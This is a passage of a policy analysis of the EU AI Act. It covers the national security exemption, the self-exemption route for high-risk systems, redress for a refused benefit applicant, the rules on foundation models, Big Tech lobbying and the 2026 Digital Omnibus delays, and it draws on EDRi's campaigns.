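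The coalition replied in the AlgorithmWatch analysis that the treaties do not justify a blanket exemption and that governments should have to justify each exception. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only what the state does by itself, so EU law applies if a government makes private companies take part. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argued that the Act goes against this ruling because its exemption covers both public and private bodies.

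That may not be enough to overturn the exemption. The ruling was about how far existing privacy law reached, and lawmakers are normally free to give a new law a narrower scope than the treaties would allow. But the ruling does mean that data protection law can still apply to a security service's AI if the data came from, say, an internet provider.

The coalition's practical objection is better. It saw no clear national procedure for checking whether the threat a government cites is real and serious enough to justify the system. The scandal over Pegasus, spyware that governments bought to use against serious threats, shows why a government's word is not enough. Article 4(2) is a good reason to keep EU regulators out of intelligence work, but it does not justify having no check at all. Lawmakers could have made the exemption depend on approval by a national court.

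How much governments will use the exemption is uncertain. Maggiore and colleagues warned that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate protests with AI surveillance. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer they interviewed, disagreed. He argued that national constitutions still protect people's rights and that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal. Vogiatzoglou also expected limited use, since few developers will want to build one version of a system for spies and another for the police. But Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics of AI in Brussels, told the journalists that oversight usually starts only after a violation and the people affected are often unable to complain.

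A similar exemption exists outside the EU in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is open to countries beyond Europe. The coalition blamed the EU for setting the precedent. Fernandez expressed a related worry in the MacArthur profile, saying that campaigners must be "really careful" about where else EU laws might be reproduced.

### Systems in use and under construction

Some of the systems the campaigners wanted to ban or restrict are already in use. By January 2025 Spain and the Netherlands had acknowledged using predictive policing, according to Maggiore and colleagues. Europol, the EU's police agency, uses facial recognition extensively, and Jones and Lanneau found that it was also adopting machine learning to analyse its large stores of data.

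Much of the border technology was still being built when their report came out in April 2025. The agency that runs the EU's databases was building software to profile people who apply for a visa or for ETIAS travel authorisation and assess whether they pose a security, "illegal immigration" or epidemic risk. The software is much like the invented ministry's, but for millions of people. The EU's asylum agency was developing a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak. A reform of Eurodac, due to apply from June 2026, adds facial images and covers children from age six.

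Jones and Lanneau wrote that they had found "no smoking guns", and that some of the most alarming ideas, such as using AI to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, existed only in studies for EU institutions. Their report has much more evidence of what agencies own and plan than of how many people a system has wrongly stopped or refused. The closed register will make that number harder to find out, and the 2026 delay means that many authorities will not have to assess their systems for years. Meanwhile, outsiders are compiling their own lists. In 2026, Wajd and Rodelli's *Shadowy surveillance* presented Access Now's research into the companies that build and profit from the EU's migration surveillance.

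## Company duties, redress and lobbying over the rules

Some companies can decide for themselves that the AI Act's main duties do not apply to them, though this exemption is narrower than the one for national security. The Commission's 2021 draft treated every system built for a purpose on the high-risk list as high-risk. Article 6 of the final Act lets a developer opt out of that classification if it concludes that its product poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights.

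### How a company opts out

The product must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves work that a person has already finished
- it looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

The exception would probably cover software that turns scanned benefit claims into searchable text. It never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, so software that rates the claimants would not qualify.

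The developer must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, show that reasoning to the national authority on request and enter the system in the EU database. Nobody has to approve the reasoning first. An authority that disagrees can order the developer to comply, and can fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules.

Chander criticised the idea while lawmakers were still negotiating it. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, she said it would give companies "full discretion" over whether their own systems were high-risk. In September 2023 EDRi and more than 100 other groups called it a "dangerous loophole", because the company that judges the risk also bears the cost of a high rating. According to *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023), the Computer & Communications Industry Association,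 whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, welcomed the exception but attacked the rest of the December deal.

The final text allows less than "full discretion", because its rule on profiling covers most systems that score or rank people, the ones EDRi worried about most. Some exception also made sense, because without one the scanning software would be subject to the same duties as software that helps decide who gets paid.

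The main weakness is detection, which depends heavily on the register because an authority is unlikely to ask for the reasoning behind a product it has never heard of. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) urged campaigners to search the register for systems that companies had wrongly exempted. These searches will miss some systems, because a company does not have to register a product it thinks falls outside the high-risk list altogether.

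The Commission tried to drop this registration duty in the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators put it back in May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. In the final text, the European Union calls registration "crucial" for public accountability but requires less detail.

### Refused a benefit

A city might buy software that scores applications for housing benefit, and an official might reject an applicant after seeing a low score. The developer cannot opt out of the high-risk rules, because eligibility for public benefits is on the high-risk list and the software profiles people. If the city had commissioned the software for itself and run it under its own name, it would have had the developer's duties as well as its own, as Iwańska and colleagues explain.

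Before using the software, the city must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how the city will use the software, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The city sends the results to the national authority and publishes a summary in the EU database.

The 2021 draft had no such duty. The 114 organisations whose demands Statewatch published that November had asked for one that would bind everyone who uses a high-risk system, and they got part of that. The duty in the Act binds only public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers can use hiring software without an assessment. The Act also does not require anyone to act on the assessment, so the city could record a serious risk of discrimination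 and carry on, although equality law would still apply.

The city must tell the applicant that it used AI. She can then ask for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This goes further than data protection law, which gives a comparable right mainly where a decision is fully automated. The coalition had wanted explanations for decisions made with any AI system the Act covers. The Act limits the right to high-risk systems, so a developer that wrongly opts out of that category also takes the right away from the people affected.

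If she suspects that the city or the developer broke the Act, she can complain to the national authority, and so can an organisation. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it does not have to investigate, and it cannot award her the benefit. The coalition had asked for three things that the Act leaves out:

- a right not to be subject to systems that break the law
- a right to a remedy, for individuals and for groups
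- a guarantee that a complaint from a public interest organisation would trigger an investigation

Lawmakers only partly provided for collective claims. They added the Act to the EU directive that lets consumer bodies sue on behalf of many people, but someone claiming a benefit from a city probably doesn't count as a consumer. Iwańska and colleagues made the more modest request that authorities give complainants feedback.

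To get her money, the applicant must still appeal against the refusal under national law, as she could before the Act. The Act gives her evidence for that appeal. An explanation showing that the official simply followed a faulty score could win it, and without the explanation she might never know there was a score. This helps her more than EDRi's harsher descriptions of the Act suggest, but it leaves all the work to her when she may be about to lose her home.

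Little of this helps someone whom a city refuses in December 2026. The Omnibus delays the impact assessment and the rules that define a high-risk system. The right to an explanation is not delayed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and a city could argue that there are none yet.

### The fight over foundation models

The city's software may depend on a large model that another company trained. In 2023 negotiators called these foundation models, and whether to regulate them became one of the hardest disputes of the final months. Parliament's June 2023 position placed duties directly on their developers.

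The developers wanted the law to regulate uses instead. According to TIME magazine, OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself but could be used in high-risk ways. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, argued in November 2023 that the Act should cover applications, not models. That month France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under their proposal, developers would have published model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and at first would have faced no penalties for breaking the code.

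The argument against rules on models was reasonable. The same model can write a birthday poem or screen benefit claims, and only the second use can lead to someone losing their home. Rules on models are also a heavier burden for a young company like Mistral than for Google. But a small firm that builds the benefits software cannot see the data the model was trained on. If the model flags more claims from people with foreign-sounding names, the firm may notice the pattern in testing, but it cannot trace the cause or repair the model. Some of the duties therefore have to fall on the model's developer, which can do both.

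The final Act mostly follows Parliament on this. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models get lighter rules. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

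The three governments' codes survived in a weaker form. A developer can follow a code of practice to show that it complies, but the duties are set by law. EDRi successfully applied to join the group that drafted the code, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. But the benefit applicant cannot use the model rules directly, because they regulate what developers owe to the Commission and to other companies. EDRi found the same gap in the 2021 draft.

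### Fernandez on corporate power

Fernandez's statements about companies mostly concern technology policy in general. The best known is that EDRi is the "underdog". It comes second-hand from Chander, who said in the European AI & Society Fund interview that Fernandez had recently told Politico this. Chander gave the interview around EDRi's twentieth anniversary, which the network celebrated in March 2023, according to EDRi's *A collective project* (2023). Chander was answering a question about twenty years of digital rights work, and the opponents she listed included surveillance states as well as Big Tech.

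In her July 2024 article, Fernandez set EDRi's work against "rising levels of Big Tech lobbying in Brussels". She named the AI Act as one of several laws the network campaigns on, but did not say what companies had done to it. She and Andrej Petrovski signed the foreword to EDRi's report on 2024, which does not mention the Act. In it, they accuse the Commission's leadership and many governments of having "chosen to side with the interests of industry", and promise to defend current and future laws against "corporate capture".

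Only the fourth text deals with the Act's enforcement, and in it EDRi speaks in its own voice rather than hers. In February 2025 EDRi posted that Fernandez and her colleague Blue Tiyavorabun were at the AI Action Summit in Paris. EDRi said that EU legislation was "under attack by Big tech" and that enforcement of the Act "remains weak". It also regretted that the summit had put business needs ahead of the public interest. The remark about enforcement came early, since the first bans had applied for only days and governments had until August to appoint the authorities that would enforce them.

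EDRi is plainly the "underdog" in money. Technology companies spend €151 million a year lobbying the EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. These figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, and appear in Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Meta alone spends more than €10 million, about four times EDRi's total income in 2025. The totals cover lobbying on every EU law that interests the companies, so they don't show how much was spent on the AI Act.

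Spending is also a poor measure of influence. In 2023 three of the EU's largest governments were close to the model developers' position, but the developers still ended up with binding rules. The two monitoring groups make a stronger claim about the Omnibus. They call it largely the result of Big Tech lobbying, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* summary of their analysis, and point out that the Commission adopted key messages from the companies. That suggests lobbying had an effect, but national leaders had been calling for simpler rules since 2024, and the Commission may have listened to them as much as to Meta.

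### Late standards and the Omnibus

The Act's timetable depended on governments appointing supervisory authorities by August 2025, and many missed the date. It also depended on technical standards that tell developers how to meet the high-risk requirements. The European standards bodies were late with these, and the lack of any standards became a reason to delay the protections. In 2021, the 114 organisations had objected to giving these bodies so much say, calling them opaque and "largely dominated by industry actors". They were concerned that industry would write weak standards.

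The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the AI part of the Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, as recorded in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council did so on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

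| Matter | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as benefits and hiring | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Systems that developers exempt themselves | Register in the EU database | Register with less detail |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Support learning, with no guaranteed level |
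| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Only developers of high-risk systems may use it | Other developers and users may too, if strictly necessary |
| AI-made sexual images without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

Under the change with the longest effect, a developer that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Private buyers, unlike public authorities, have no final date for complying. Hiring software that a company launches in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Products that developers frequently rebuild will lose this protection sooner than a simple scoring tool that stays unchanged.

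The wider permission to use sensitive data, by contrast, could help with EDRi's concerns. The city could now check whether its benefits software rejects people of one ethnic origin more often, which is difficult without data on ethnicity. But the change also lets more organisations handle such data, although they must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

### Whether simplification was justified

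Officials defend the Omnibus as a way to make the Act workable. The final text says that keeping the original date for the high-risk rules was not justified, because applying them without standards or authorities would have raised costs too much. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, promised "greater legal certainty". Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

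Some critics wanted the changes to go much further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

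EDRi's campaign against the Omnibus came after Fernandez's tenure. In October 2025 the network gathered more than 100 delegates to plan joint opposition to deregulation, and on the day of the proposal it put up billboards across Brussels. In its report on that year, EDRi described the EU's plans as drastic cuts to protective laws "in the guise of simplification". EDRi's Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal told Belfiore (2026), in *EDRi : « On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles »*, that the Commission seemed to listen more to those who break the rules. Fernandez might well agree, since she attacked a "deregulation agenda" in the 2024 foreword, but she wrote that before the Omnibus existed.

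The officials have a good case on AI inside products. Manufacturers of lifts or medical devices already answer to a safety regulator, and repeating the same paperwork protects nobody. Developers of scoring software also have some reason to ask for the standard before they have to meet it.

The argument is much weaker for the city, which does not need a European technical standard to write down whom its software might harm or to tell an applicant why it refused her. Lawmakers could have postponed the developers' technical duties and kept the original date for public authorities' impact assessments and explanations. EDRi exaggerates when it describes the AI part of the Omnibus as drastic cuts, since most of the duties survive and there are two new bans. But delaying the assessments and explanations made people wait for these protections without solving a problem that anyone had shown.

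"Drastic cuts" may better describe the other part of the package, which changes data protection law. Member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, described that position as more AI training and less privacy. A study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the Commission's version would weaken employees' data rights, which Uber drivers have used to obtain their records and defend themselves at work. The benefit applicant would also have to rely on data protection law until the AI Act's own duties start.
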